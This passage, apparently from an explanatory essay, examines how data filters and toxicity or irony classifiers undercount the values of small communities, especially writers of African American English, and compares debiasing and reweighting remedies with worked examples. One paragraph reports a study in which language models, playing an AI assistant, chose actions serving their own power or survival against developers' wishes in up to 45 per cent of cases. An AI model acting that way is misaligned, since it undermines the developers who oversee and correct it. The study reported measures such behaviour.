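| A | 900,000 | 360,000 (40%) | 846,000 | 338,400 (40%) |
| B, strong dialect | 60,000 | 48,000 (80%) | 20,400 | 16,320 (80%) |
| B, standard English | 40,000 | 22,000 (55%) | 37,600 | 20,680 (55%) |
| All of B | 100,000 | 70,000 (70%) | 58,000 | 37,000 (63.8%) |
| A and B together | 1,000,000 | 430,000 (43%) | 904,000 | 375,400 (41.5%) |

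The filter does not remove statements based on the values they express, so the share that affirms *V* stays the same within each kind of writing. B's estimate still falls from 70 to 63.8 per cent, because filtering reduces strong dialect from 60 to 35 per cent of B's statements. The pooled estimate falls by just 1.5 percentage points, so a researcher who looked only at the total would hardly notice the change.

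Most of that pooled fall comes from B's smaller share of the statements, rather than from dialect differences inside B. If 70 per cent of B's statements had affirmed *V* in both kinds of English, B's own estimate would have stayed correct, but the pooled figure would still have dropped to 41.9 per cent because B would have supplied 6.4 per cent of the statements instead of 10.

If only 2 per cent of A's statements affirm *V*, the pooled share falls from 8.8 to 6.0 per cent, a loss of almost a third. If nobody in A affirms it, the share falls from 7.0 to 4.1 per cent. Small groups with distinctive values therefore lose the most. A's writing keeps a value in the collection when A also holds it, but when only B does, the value's share falls with B's retention rate. The overall retention rate hardly changes because A wrote nearly all the text.

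Collecting more text filtered in the same way would not correct the estimate, because it would reduce only the random sampling error. With 58,000 statements from B, that error is already about 0.2 percentage points, while the bias is 6.2 points.

The filter would instead have exaggerated B's support for *V* if B's strong-dialect statements had affirmed *V* less often than its standard ones. Filters also differ in which groups they affect most. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that the C4 list removed more mentions of Western women than of Western men (4.2 against 2.3 per cent), while a quality filter removed more mentions of the men (45 against 33 per cent).

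### Whether values vary with dialect

The example depends on an invented 25-point difference between B's two kinds of writing. With these removal rates, every 4 points of difference would shift B's estimate by about 1 point. To measure the real difference, researchers would need texts by people who had also answered questions about their values, and the filtering studies recorded no such answers.

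There are indirect reasons to expect the values expressed in African American English (AAE) text to differ somewhat from those in other text. Use of AAE varies by region and generation, and so do opinions on many moral questions. Some people also use local speech partly to express loyalty. In 1963 the linguist William Labov reported that on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, residents who felt attached to island life used a local pronunciation more than those who wanted to leave. But Labov studied vowels and feelings about home, so his findings are weak evidence of how AAE in writing relates to views on punishment or charity.

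The same person may also express different values in different situations. Someone may write to friends in dialect about family and faith, but write about tax policy in standard English. A filter that removed the dialect text would lose evidence of some of that person's values, even though their other writing remained in the collection. A relation between dialect and expressed values therefore seems likely, but its size and direction are unknown and probably vary from one value to another.

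### Detoxified models and African American English

Researchers can test the effects of removing language by comparing the same language model before and after the removal. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four methods for making it produce less toxic text, all based on a collection of online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The method closest to filtering a training collection continued the model's training on the non-toxic comments alone. Two others steered the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. The last had the model write ten continuations and returned the least toxic.

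Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers used harmless AAE tweets and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, which kept the message the same while the dialect changed.

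Detoxification raised perplexity on all the harmless text, but more on AAE and on tweets that mentioned minorities. With one steering method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Each token in the second group became, on average, less than a quarter as likely as before. With another method, the ratio of perplexity on AAE to perplexity on white-aligned English rose from about 3 in the original model to almost 400 at the strongest detoxification setting tested. That setting was extreme, and the main comparison used a much weaker one.

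Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 100 half-tweets by the original and detoxified models, and found that the detoxified models stayed on topic less well when the tweet was in AAE. One tweet began with its writer confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, an act that implies a moral judgement. In the AAE version, one detoxified model continued with a remark about Michigan and another with gibberish. The original model's continuation was an obscene line, which was hardly better evidence of the writer's values.

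This experiment isolates the effect of detoxification, because everything else about the model stayed the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of filtering a training collection, since all the models began with GPT-2's original training. It also doesn't measure values. The paired tweets had the same message, so the result shows that the models became worse at predicting a way of writing, which could in principle happen without changing how a model describes those writers' beliefs.

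### Whose opinions models express

Other researchers have asked language models survey questions and compared the answers with people's. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They measured how well a model's distribution of answers *D*₁ matched a group's distribution *D*₂ across a set of questions *Q*:

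$$A(D_1,D_2;Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of possible answers, and *WD* is the smallest average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", the first of four options, a model that always chooses the second option scores 0.67, and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

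Some of the models had learned only from web text, while others had received further training on human feedback. The table compares one OpenAI model of each kind.

| Group | davinci (text only) | text-davinci-003 (with feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

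The model with feedback matched all of these groups less well, though the decline was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. The match was poorer partly because the model usually gave more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single answer, whereas people within a group disagree. All nine models matched people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent worshippers comparatively poorly.

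The results for davinci complicate the case against filters. The quality filter for its model family, GPT-3, favoured school newspapers from wealthier areas, yet davinci's answers were slightly closer to those of poorer Americans. Filtering in favour of wealthier writers evidently doesn't lead directly to a model that shares their opinions. However, ada, a much smaller OpenAI model, matched every income group better than davinci did. A weak model may score well by spreading its answers across the options, so davinci's slight lean towards poorer respondents may not reflect anything it learned about their views.

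*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison across countries. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey questions, sampled 1,000 responses to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across 49 countries, GPT's answers were less similar to people's answers the more a country differed culturally from the United States (a correlation of −0.70).

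Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, since people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate or use the internet, and their writing is harder to collect. In that case, much of the missing text never reached a filter. But they didn't change the training text or compare models with and without feedback. Neither their study nor the one by Santurkar and colleagues isolates the effect of filtering.

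Later comparisons have the same limitation. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that models made in China also answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and that asking in Chinese or assigning the model a Chinese identity reduced the skew only slightly. The paper suggests several causes, including the available text, feedback training, and Chinese developers' possible use of answers generated by American models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of people on the concerns that Jonathan Haidt's theory treats as the foundations of morality. More capable models differed more from the human sample.

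### Experiments and correlations with training text

Researchers need access to both the training text and the feedback to separate their effects. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines three families of open models whose training collections are public. The researchers classified samples of documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as stricter migration rules or a larger welfare state, and asked the models about the same policies. The balance of support and opposition in the documents had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' answers.

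These correlations are not strong evidence that models learn their opinions from the text. The collections resembled one another even more, with an average correlation of 0.96, so almost any collection would have predicted almost any model's answers. Each correlation is also based on only eight policies. Ceron and colleagues describe the relation as an association, not a causal effect.

The collections had gone through different filters, yet all leaned the same way on all eight policies. This suggests that filtering may seldom reverse the majority view in a large collection, as does the pooled estimate in the worked example. The strength of the lean varied, and on two policies it was about twice as strong in the more heavily curated collections as in the less curated ones. The study did not cover separate communities, where the example predicts a larger error.

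Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch, with and without text about AI, to see whether stories of dangerous machines make a model behave more like one. Their word list flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training text, and they replaced the flagged documents with repeated samples of the rest to keep both collections the same size. They then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, one of which served its own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The model trained on unfiltered text chose that action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for the model trained on filtered text.

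Removing text on a subject can therefore change the choices a model makes about that subject. The experiment tested AI behaviour, not any community's values, and it compared one model of each kind, so chance in training may explain some of the difference. The experiment also gives a reason not to treat a model's answers as a simple count of statements. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, about 1 per cent of the training text, lowered the rate from 45 to 9 per cent, a larger effect than removing 9.3 per cent of the text had. So losing a small community's writing might change a model more than the worked example suggests, or less if the model learns little from rare text.

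*FineVision* (2025), a paper on training models that interpret images, cites 2024 research in which filtering out non-English captions weakened a model's understanding of other cultures and its performance for under-represented social and economic groups. The same filter improved scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer might have thought it worked.

Training after the main stage can narrow the range of views a model expresses, even when nobody removes any text. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of six cultural differences, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the opposite point of view when asked, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed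 it. The experiment isolates the effect of this later training, so a community's absence from a finished chatbot's answers is weak evidence that a filter removed the community's writing.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) helps reconcile these results. It found that models distinguish kinds of moral concern after training on web text, and that later training strengthens or weakens those distinctions but does not create them. Gaps in the web text may therefore limit what later training can bring out, although no experiment has tested this for a community whose dialect a filter removed.

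### If communities share most values

Lost text would matter less if communities mostly agreed. In the worked example, if 40 per cent of B's statements in each kind of English had affirmed *V*, the filter could have removed all of B without changing the pooled estimate.

This objection has some support. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 American groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. On many questions, one group's answers would give a fair idea of another's. But averages over many questions hide the contentious ones, on which Democrats and Republicans, for example, differ widely. Communities may also agree that honesty and loyalty are good but disagree about which comes first when a relative breaks the law.

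A researcher who has only filtered text can't safely use the objection, because they would need a fair sample of what B wrote to confirm that B shares A's values.

### What an ideal reader could infer

A sufficiently intelligent reader might infer the missing views from the text that remains. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a powerful AI would already have to infer what people would want under conditions that have never existed, so inferring what they once wrote may seem easier.

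In the example, a reader who knew the removal rates and recognised strong dialect could count each surviving strong-dialect statement about three times (1 ÷ 0.34). This would restore B's estimate to 70 per cent if the surviving statements were typical of those removed, but the surviving text can't show whether they were. The filter removed 42,000 of B's 100,000 statements, so the true share affirming *V* could be anywhere from 37 per cent, if all the removed statements rejected it, to 79 per cent, if they all affirmed it. The same 58,000 statements would survive in either case, so even a highly intelligent reader would need other evidence, such as surveys, observed behaviour or a sample of the removed text.

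Current models also have trouble with easier versions of this task. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as members of a particular group, most matched that group somewhat better, but the gaps between groups remained. Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person might complete sentences beginning "I am". It mostly gave personal traits, as people in rich Western countries typically do, whereas people in many other places more often mention family and social roles. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, five GPT models gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever culture the prompt specified.

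Some newer evidence is more favourable to the objection. Dierking and colleagues used models that could readily answer from either side of a cultural difference. One-sided training weakened this ability, but a short course of training on recognising each side restored much of what was lost. A model can therefore retain knowledge that it no longer uses. But the researchers had examples of both views, and nobody can build such training for a view that a filter has removed entirely from the record.

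### When the removed text was insincere

Filters also remove jokes, lyrics and advertisements, which would otherwise distort the estimate. Whether a filter improves the estimate overall depends on how much of this text there is.

Suppose B's 100,000 sincere statements are mixed with ironic passages, only 10 per cent of which affirm *V* when read literally. The filter removes the same sincere statements as before, along with 80 per cent of the ironic passages. B's true share is still 70 per cent.

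| Ironic passages | Estimate without filter | Estimate with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67.1% | 62.9% |
| 20,000 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| 50,000 | 50.0% | 55.9% |

The filter makes the estimate worse when there are few ironic passages and improves it when there are many, although the result is still far from 70 per cent. With 20,000 ironic passages, the filter replaces one error with another of almost the same size, and anyone comparing the estimates before and after filtering would mistakenly conclude that nothing was wrong.

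The objection is therefore sound, but it justifies removing text only when the filter is good enough at finding insincerity. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues didn't measure sincerity, so it can't show which row of the table is closest to real web pages.

### Counting texts, people or communities

An estimate of human values also depends on how much each statement counts. Pooling all texts gives the most influence to people who write the most. Counting each person equally is closer to Yudkowsky's idea that nobody deserves a larger vote, while counting each community equally ensures that small groups still affect the estimate.

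To compare these methods, suppose everyone in the worked example wrote ten statements and each person in B used only one kind of English. The researcher averages each person's remaining statements before averaging across people. The table gives the estimates before and after filtering.

| What counts equally | If 40% of A's statements affirm *V* | If 2% of A's statements affirm *V* |
|---|---|---|
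| Each text | 43.0% → 41.5% | 8.8% → 6.0% |
| Each person | 43.0% → 43.0% | 8.8% → 8.7% |
| Each community | 55.0% → 51.9% | 36.0% → 32.9% |

Counting people almost removes the bias here, because few people lose everything they wrote. If the filter removes each strong-dialect statement independently, the chance that it removes all ten of one writer's statements is 0.66 to the tenth power, or 1.6 per cent. If each person wrote only two statements, 44 per cent of the strong-dialect writers would lose both, and B's own estimate would fall to 66.5 per cent. With one statement each, counting people would be the same as counting texts. The advantage would also disappear if the filter always removed the same people's statements, for instance because they used a listed word in every post. Most web text also carries no reliable sign of who wrote it, which makes people hard to count.

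Counting communities equally gives B half of the influence, however little of its text survives, so any distortion within B has a large effect on the estimate. The error in the first column is therefore larger than when each text counts equally. The researcher must also decide how to define a community. AAE speakers get one share if they are treated as one community, but would get several if they were divided by region, religion or age.

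International surveys also require a choice between weighting countries equally and weighting them by population. Atari and colleagues compared GPT with national averages, so a small country influenced their correlation as much as a large one. This works for finding which cultures a model resembles, but averaging those countries would not give the view of the average person.

The method of counting matters most when a system turns an estimate into a single answer. Dierking and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result of a common kind of feedback training, which starts from a base model and rewards some answers more than others:

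$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π is the probability of answer *y* to question *x*, *r* is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose 49 per cent of A's statements affirmed *V*. If every text counted equally, the pooled share would be 51.1 per cent before filtering and 49.9 per cent afterwards. If a developer used these shares as rewards for affirming *V*, with β at 100 and a base model that affirmed *V* half the time, the trained model would affirm *V* 90 per cent of the time without the filter and 47 per cent of the time with it. Lowering the estimate by little more than one percentage point would therefore stop the model from affirming *V* in most of its answers.

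## Ways to correct the bias and what each costs

In the worked example, the filter lowered Community B's estimate from 70 to 63.8 per cent. Developers can try to prevent such a drop by changing the labels, the training or the threshold. Researchers can try to undo it afterwards by reweighting the text or having experts check a sample. Most tests of these remedies concern toxicity in African American English (AAE) tweets, and a few concern irony. No published test appears to measure whether any of the remedies brings an estimate of people's values closer to the truth.

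### Labels that preserve disagreement

A team can start by asking people who speak a variety to label the texts written in it. Their labels will probably differ from outsiders' labels, since even crowdworkers who were merely told a tweet's dialect called fewer AAE tweets offensive. It is less clear how much this improves the classifier. When Joshi and colleagues trained sarcasm classifiers on outsiders' labels, the drop in performance was not statistically significant. Suitable annotators can also be hard to find. Dorn and colleagues had only three AAE speakers to judge emotion in AAE tweets.

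In-group annotators also disagree with one another, as they did about whether to report posts containing slurs. Perspectivist labelling, which *MultiPICo* used, keeps every annotator's answer instead of only the majority's. A classifier can then learn to predict either a soft label, which is the share of annotators who would call a text ironic, or a particular annotator's answer.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 15 teams attempted these predictions, partly with the irony labels from *MultiPICo*. The best system predicted individual annotators' irony labels with an error rate of 28.9 per cent. Always guessing the most common label gave an error rate of 31.6 per cent, and no other team did significantly better than this baseline. Systems were somewhat better at predicting how a text's annotators would split. The best one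 misjudged the share who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a fixed guess.

The winning team showed a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as possible before asking it to predict the next one. These examples helped a lot, while the annotator's age, gender and other details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful. But every annotator in the test had also labelled training examples, so the contest can't show whether a system could predict the judgement of a community member whose labels it had never seen.

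Soft labels can also increase the error that matters most here. In *Perspectives in Play* (2025), Muscato, Passaro and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on the English irony labels in *EPIC*, once with majority labels and once with soft labels. The soft-label version matched the annotators' division of opinion much more closely. It also had a higher macro-averaged F-score for predicting the majority's verdict (69.4, up from 66.8), but its accuracy was lower (74.4 per cent, down from 79.1).

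Those scores, which fit a test set of 450 replies, show that the soft-label version recognised 76 ironic replies instead of 41. It also wrongly flagged 56 more replies that most annotators considered sincere, bringing its total to two to three times that of the majority-label version. Choosing by F-score would again favour the version that discarded more sincere text. A higher threshold might remove this disadvantage, and a researcher who used the predicted share directly, without turning it into a verdict, would not need a threshold.

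### Who speaks for a community

Once a system can predict how each annotator would label a text, someone must decide whose labels count. In jury learning, developed by Mitchell Gordon and others, the developer specifies the make-up of a panel and the classifier predicts the panel's verdict. A panel judging online harassment might include more women and Black people, because they are frequent targets. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues discuss this approach in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023).

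Even when all the annotators are in-group, the choice of panel can decide the result. Suppose 60 per cent of a community's younger members would take a phrase as a joke, but only 20 per cent of its older members would. By majority vote, a panel of young people would call the phrase ironic, while a panel with equal numbers of young and old would call it sincere by 60 to 40 per cent. Jury learning makes the choice of panel visible, but it gives no reason to prefer one panel to the other.

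Mokhberian and colleagues designed a model to represent annotators who label few texts or often disagree with the majority. It learns a set of numbers for each annotator from that person's labels and adds them to the numbers that represent the text. On irony, the average F-score per annotator rose only from 58.6 to 59.7, a change smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the ordinary model. The benefit was clearer on the toxicity labels from the dialect-priming experiment. The ordinary model was 20 percentage points less accurate for the quarter of annotators who most often disagreed with the majority, and the new model reduced that gap to 5 points.

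An annotator may disagree with the majority because of a different background or because of carelessness, and the model can't distinguish the two. Mokhberian and colleagues also warn that a coordinated group could gain influence over a system that gives more weight to rare opinions. For example, if a few people labeled a rival community's sermons as satire, a method designed to preserve minority views would preserve those labels.

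### Hiding dialect from the classifier

New labels are expensive, so several teams have tried to correct a classifier that learns from the old ones. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to stop the classifier from using dialect. Their system has an encoder *H*, which turns a text into numbers, a classifier *C*, which predicts toxicity from those numbers, and an adversary *D*, which tries to tell from the same numbers whether the text is in AAE. After ordinary training, the researchers alternated between improving the adversary and adjusting the other two parts to minimise

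$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha\,L\big(C(H(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(D(H(x_i)),\,0.5\big)\Big]$$

Here *x_i* is a text, *y_i* is its toxicity label and *L* measures the error of a prediction. The first term rewards correct toxicity predictions. The second rewards the encoder when the adversary's best prediction is a probability of 0.5, meaning it can no longer infer the dialect from the encoder's numbers. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

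On the Founta collection, the false-positive rate for abuse in AAE tweets fell from 20.9 to 17.7 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point. In a further test on 20,000 tweets associated with African American users, all of which the researchers assumed to be harmless, the rate fell from 16.4 to 14.3 per cent, or about 430 fewer tweets wrongly flagged. On the Davidson collection, however, the false-positive rate for AAE tweets rose from 38.3 to 42.6 per cent. That increase amounts to about two tweets, because annotators had labelled 97 per cent of the AAE test tweets toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones.

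More generally, Xia and colleagues could not remove all trace of dialect without a sharp loss of accuracy. This makes sense if the words that indicate AAE also help to show whether a tweet is abusive. Hiding the dialect may even be the wrong aim when judging sincerity, because a reader needs to recognise the dozens to know that an insult about somebody's mother is part of a game.

In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) took the opposite approach and trained one model both to recognise AAE and to judge posts for offensiveness, lewdness and three related properties. They hoped that learning the dialect would stop the model from misclassifying "random-ass bar" as obscene. They report smaller differences in performance between AAE and other posts, and better results than earlier systems on four of the five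 properties. They did not test sincerity, but their approach keeps information that a classifier would need to judge it.

### Correcting the training examples

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several ways of correcting a classifier with a simple attempt to correct its labels. All the classifiers were trained on the Founta collection. One method trained the classifier alongside a deliberately crude model whose only input was the probability of each dialect, so that the main classifier would learn to rely on other evidence. This lowered the false-positive rate for AAE only slightly, from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent. Training on only the hardest third of the examples lowered it to 13.7 per cent. The idea is that a superficial clue, such as a swear word, is often what makes an example easy.

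To correct the labels, the researchers had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84 per cent of them on average. A classifier trained on the new labels had a false-positive rate of 12.7 per cent, the lowest in the study.

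The relabelled version was also the only one that clearly narrowed the racial gap in how often tweets were flagged. The original classifier flagged 12.6 per cent of tweets by African Americans and 7.2 per cent of those by white people, a difference of 5.4 points. Relabelling cut the difference to 3.7 points. Training on the hardest examples reduced false positives in AAE but left the difference at 5.3 points. Correcting errors in text that a detector classifies as AAE therefore doesn't necessarily help the people who speak it.

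Zhou and colleagues warn against using the translation step in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE and sometimes produces toxic text itself. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers instead. The method would also work poorly for irony, because it assumes that a text and its translation deserve the same label, and a translation can remove the joke. If a program rewrote the indirect remark "Mama must have moved" as "You should visit your mother", the new sentence would be sincere.

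### A specialist classifier for AAE

In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), Halevy, Harris and colleagues added a specialist classifier for tweets in AAE. A general classifier first labels every tweet. If it flags one, the Blodgett detector estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE, and the specialist relabels the tweet if that probability is at least 0.6. To build the specialist, they took a version of BERT with extra training on tweets by African Americans and trained it on the AAE tweets in the labelled collection.

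The next table shows the false-positive rates for AAE tweets before and after each team's correction. The starting rates differ because the teams used different models and defined AAE tweets differently, so the rates can be compared only within a row.

| Correction | Training collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding dialect (Xia) | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Hiding dialect (Xia) | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
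| Hardest third of examples (Zhou) | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Relabelling (Zhou) | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Specialist classifier (Halevy) | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Specialist classifier (Halevy) | Four collections combined | 30.0% | 27.7% |

The specialist's improvement on the Founta collection is weaker evidence than it appears, because only 17 of the 117 AAE test tweets had a harmless label and the change amounts to less than one tweet on average. On the four combined collections, the system still flagged AAE tweets 2.8 times as often as others. The original annotators had labelled 94 per cent of the AAE tweets in those collections toxic, and the specialist learned from the same labels.

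When Halevy and colleagues trained the system to find only hate speech, it missed 80 per cent of the AAE tweets that annotators had called hateful, up from 52 per cent. Part of that increase may be an improvement, since the annotators may have wrongly labelled some of those tweets hateful. The researchers examined 17 AAE tweets that one version of the system had misclassified and attributed six of the errors to the original label. But three of the 17 were toxic tweets that the dialect detector had mistaken for AAE. One of them attacked Haitians, so a method meant to protect Black speakers let through abuse of Black people.

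Other attempts also suggest that the training examples limit what these methods can achieve. Halevy and colleagues also tested a method that penalises a classifier for scoring AAE tweets differently from other tweets. On the combined collections, it made training so unstable that the average F-score fell from 0.89 to 0.23. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, found that simple corrections could reduce the gap between dialects, but that how well they worked depended heavily on how the training collection was put together.

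### Separate thresholds and what they can equalise

A team can leave the scores alone and set a different threshold for each dialect. Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from a threshold that looks neutral but turns biased scores into unequal treatment. If a dialect's features add 0.2 to the irony score of every passage written in it, a threshold of 0.7 for that dialect and 0.5 for other text would cancel the difference. To set the thresholds, the team needs a sample of sincere passages from each community. It can then choose, for each community, the threshold at which the classifier flags, say, 5 per cent of the sample.

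This equalises the false-positive rates, but it can't equalise everything. Precision, the share of flagged passages that really are ironic, also depends on how much irony a community writes:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{(1-s)\,\text{TPR}}{(1-s)\,\text{TPR}+s\,\text{FPR}}$$

As before, *s* is the share of sincere passages, TPR is the share of ironic passages that the classifier flags, and FPR is the false-positive rate. Suppose Community A writes 900 sincere and 100 ironic passages, while Community C writes 700 sincere and 300 ironic ones. The classifier flags 80 per cent of the ironic passages in both.

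| | Community A | Community C, equal false-positive rate | Community C, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic passages flagged | 80 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Sincere passages flagged by mistake | 45 of 900 | 35 of 700 | 135 of 700 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 19.3% |
| Precision | 64% | 87% | 64% |

When false-positive rates are equal, a flag is more reliable for C than for A. One way to make flags equally reliable is to misjudge almost four times as large a share of C's sincere passages. The only way to equalise both reliability and false-positive rates is to catch 62 of C's ironic passages instead of 240, which leaves most of them in the collection.

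Equal false-positive rates are a better choice than equal precision for preserving sincere statements, because precision describes only the flagged text, not the sincere text as a whole. Even with equal rates, irony makes up 2 per cent of what remains from A after filtering and 8 per cent of what remains from C, so C's estimate includes a larger share of statements that their authors didn't mean.

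Separate thresholds also require a guess about each writer's group. Spliethöver and colleagues tested the Blodgett detector against labels based partly on users' locations and neighbourhood demographics. The detector found 64 per cent of the AAE tweets and mislabelled 23 per cent of the others as AAE. At those rates, more than a third of AAE texts would get the wrong threshold. If only one text in 100 were in AAE, about 97 per cent of the texts given the AAE threshold would be in another variety. The team's own detector made fewer mistakes but would face the same problem with a rare dialect.

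Guessing a writer's dialect can amount to guessing their ethnicity, and a system that stores the guess creates a sensitive record about someone who never agreed to it. Deleting the guess after choosing a threshold reduces this risk, but then nobody can check whether the system treated each group fairly. Xia's method needs dialect estimates only for its training texts, which is an advantage over separate thresholds and Halevy's specialist classifier.

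### Keeping flagged text and reweighting the rest

A filter does less lasting damage if it records a score and deletes nothing. A researcher can then weight each statement by the estimated probability that it is sincere. If *p_i* is that probability and *v_i* is 1 when the statement affirms a value and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The weights are accurate only if the probabilities are. In the worked example, all of B's 100,000 statements are sincere. Suppose a biased classifier gives the strong-dialect ones half the weight of the standard ones. B's estimate is then 65.7 per cent, closer to the true 70 per cent than the filter's 63.8, but still too low. Keeping the text lets someone with a better classifier replace the weights later.

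If a filter has already deleted text, inverse-probability weighting can sometimes correct the estimate. Each surviving statement counts for itself and for similar ones that the filter removed. With *π_i* as the probability that the filter keeps a statement of that kind,

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i v_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

The filter in the worked example kept 34 per cent of B's strong-dialect statements and 94 per cent of its standard ones. Weighting by the inverse of these rates counts each remaining strong-dialect statement 2.94 times and each remaining standard one 1.06 times.

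| | Kept | Probability of being kept | Weighted total | Weighted number that affirm *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dialect | 20,400 | 0.34 | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| Standard English | 37,600 | 0.94 | 40,000 | 22,000 |
| All of B | 58,000 | | 100,000 | 70,000 (70%) |

This works only if the surviving statements are typical of those removed, and they may not be if the filter uses a word list. Suppose the 39,600 strong-dialect statements removed were exactly those with a listed word, and that 90 per cent of them affirmed *V*. To match B's original total, about 61 per cent of the surviving strong-dialect statements must affirm it. The weighted estimate for B is then only 58.4 per cent. The figure of 34 per cent was an average over statements the filter was certain to keep and others it was certain to remove. No statements with a listed word survived to be weighted, and the formula would require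 dividing by zero.

The operator of the filter can prevent this with little effort by keeping a small random sample of what it removes. If the operator kept 1 per cent of the flagged statements in this example, the researcher would have 396 and could count each one 100 times. The estimate would then be correct on average, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points from sampling those statements. The operator would also have to publish the sampling rate before the rest of the text is gone.

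### Correcting machine labels with a few expert ones

Even with a complete collection, nobody can read millions of statements. A researcher can have a language model label all of them and experts label a small sample, then use the sample to measure the model's error. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat H_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j-\hat H_j\right)$$

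The first part is the average of the machine labels Ĥ over all *N* texts. The second is the average difference between the expert labels *H* and the machine labels on a random sample of *n* texts.

Suppose a model classifies 62 per cent of B's original 100,000 statements as affirming *V*. Experts then label a random 400 of the 100,000. They mark 40 as affirmations that the model did not, and the model marks 8 that they did not, so the model's figure is 8 percentage points too low in the sample. Adding these 8 points to the 62 gives an estimate of 70 per cent. Its standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for an estimate from the experts' 400 labels alone.

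The corrected estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, because the random sample reveals the bias. The sample must be random because, if the experts read only the statements that looked interesting or easy to understand, the difference they found might not apply to the rest. It must also come from the text before filtering. Experts who checked only B's surviving statements would arrive at about 63.8 per cent.

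Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, extended the method to questions that different groups of readers answer differently. They estimated a separate average for each age group instead of assuming a single right answer. Their adaptive version predicts where the model will be least accurate, collects more human labels there, and corrects for the uneven sampling with inverse-probability weights. They tested it on ratings of how offensive or polite people found short texts, using 200 of the 1,000 human labels available for each task. The table shows the average error across three age groups and how often the estimated range contained the group's true average.

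| Method | Offensiveness: error in points | Range correct | Politeness: error in points | Range correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 20.1 | 11.7% | 7.5 | 88.3% |
| With a uniform random sample | 3.9 | 95.0% | 6.4 | 95.0% |
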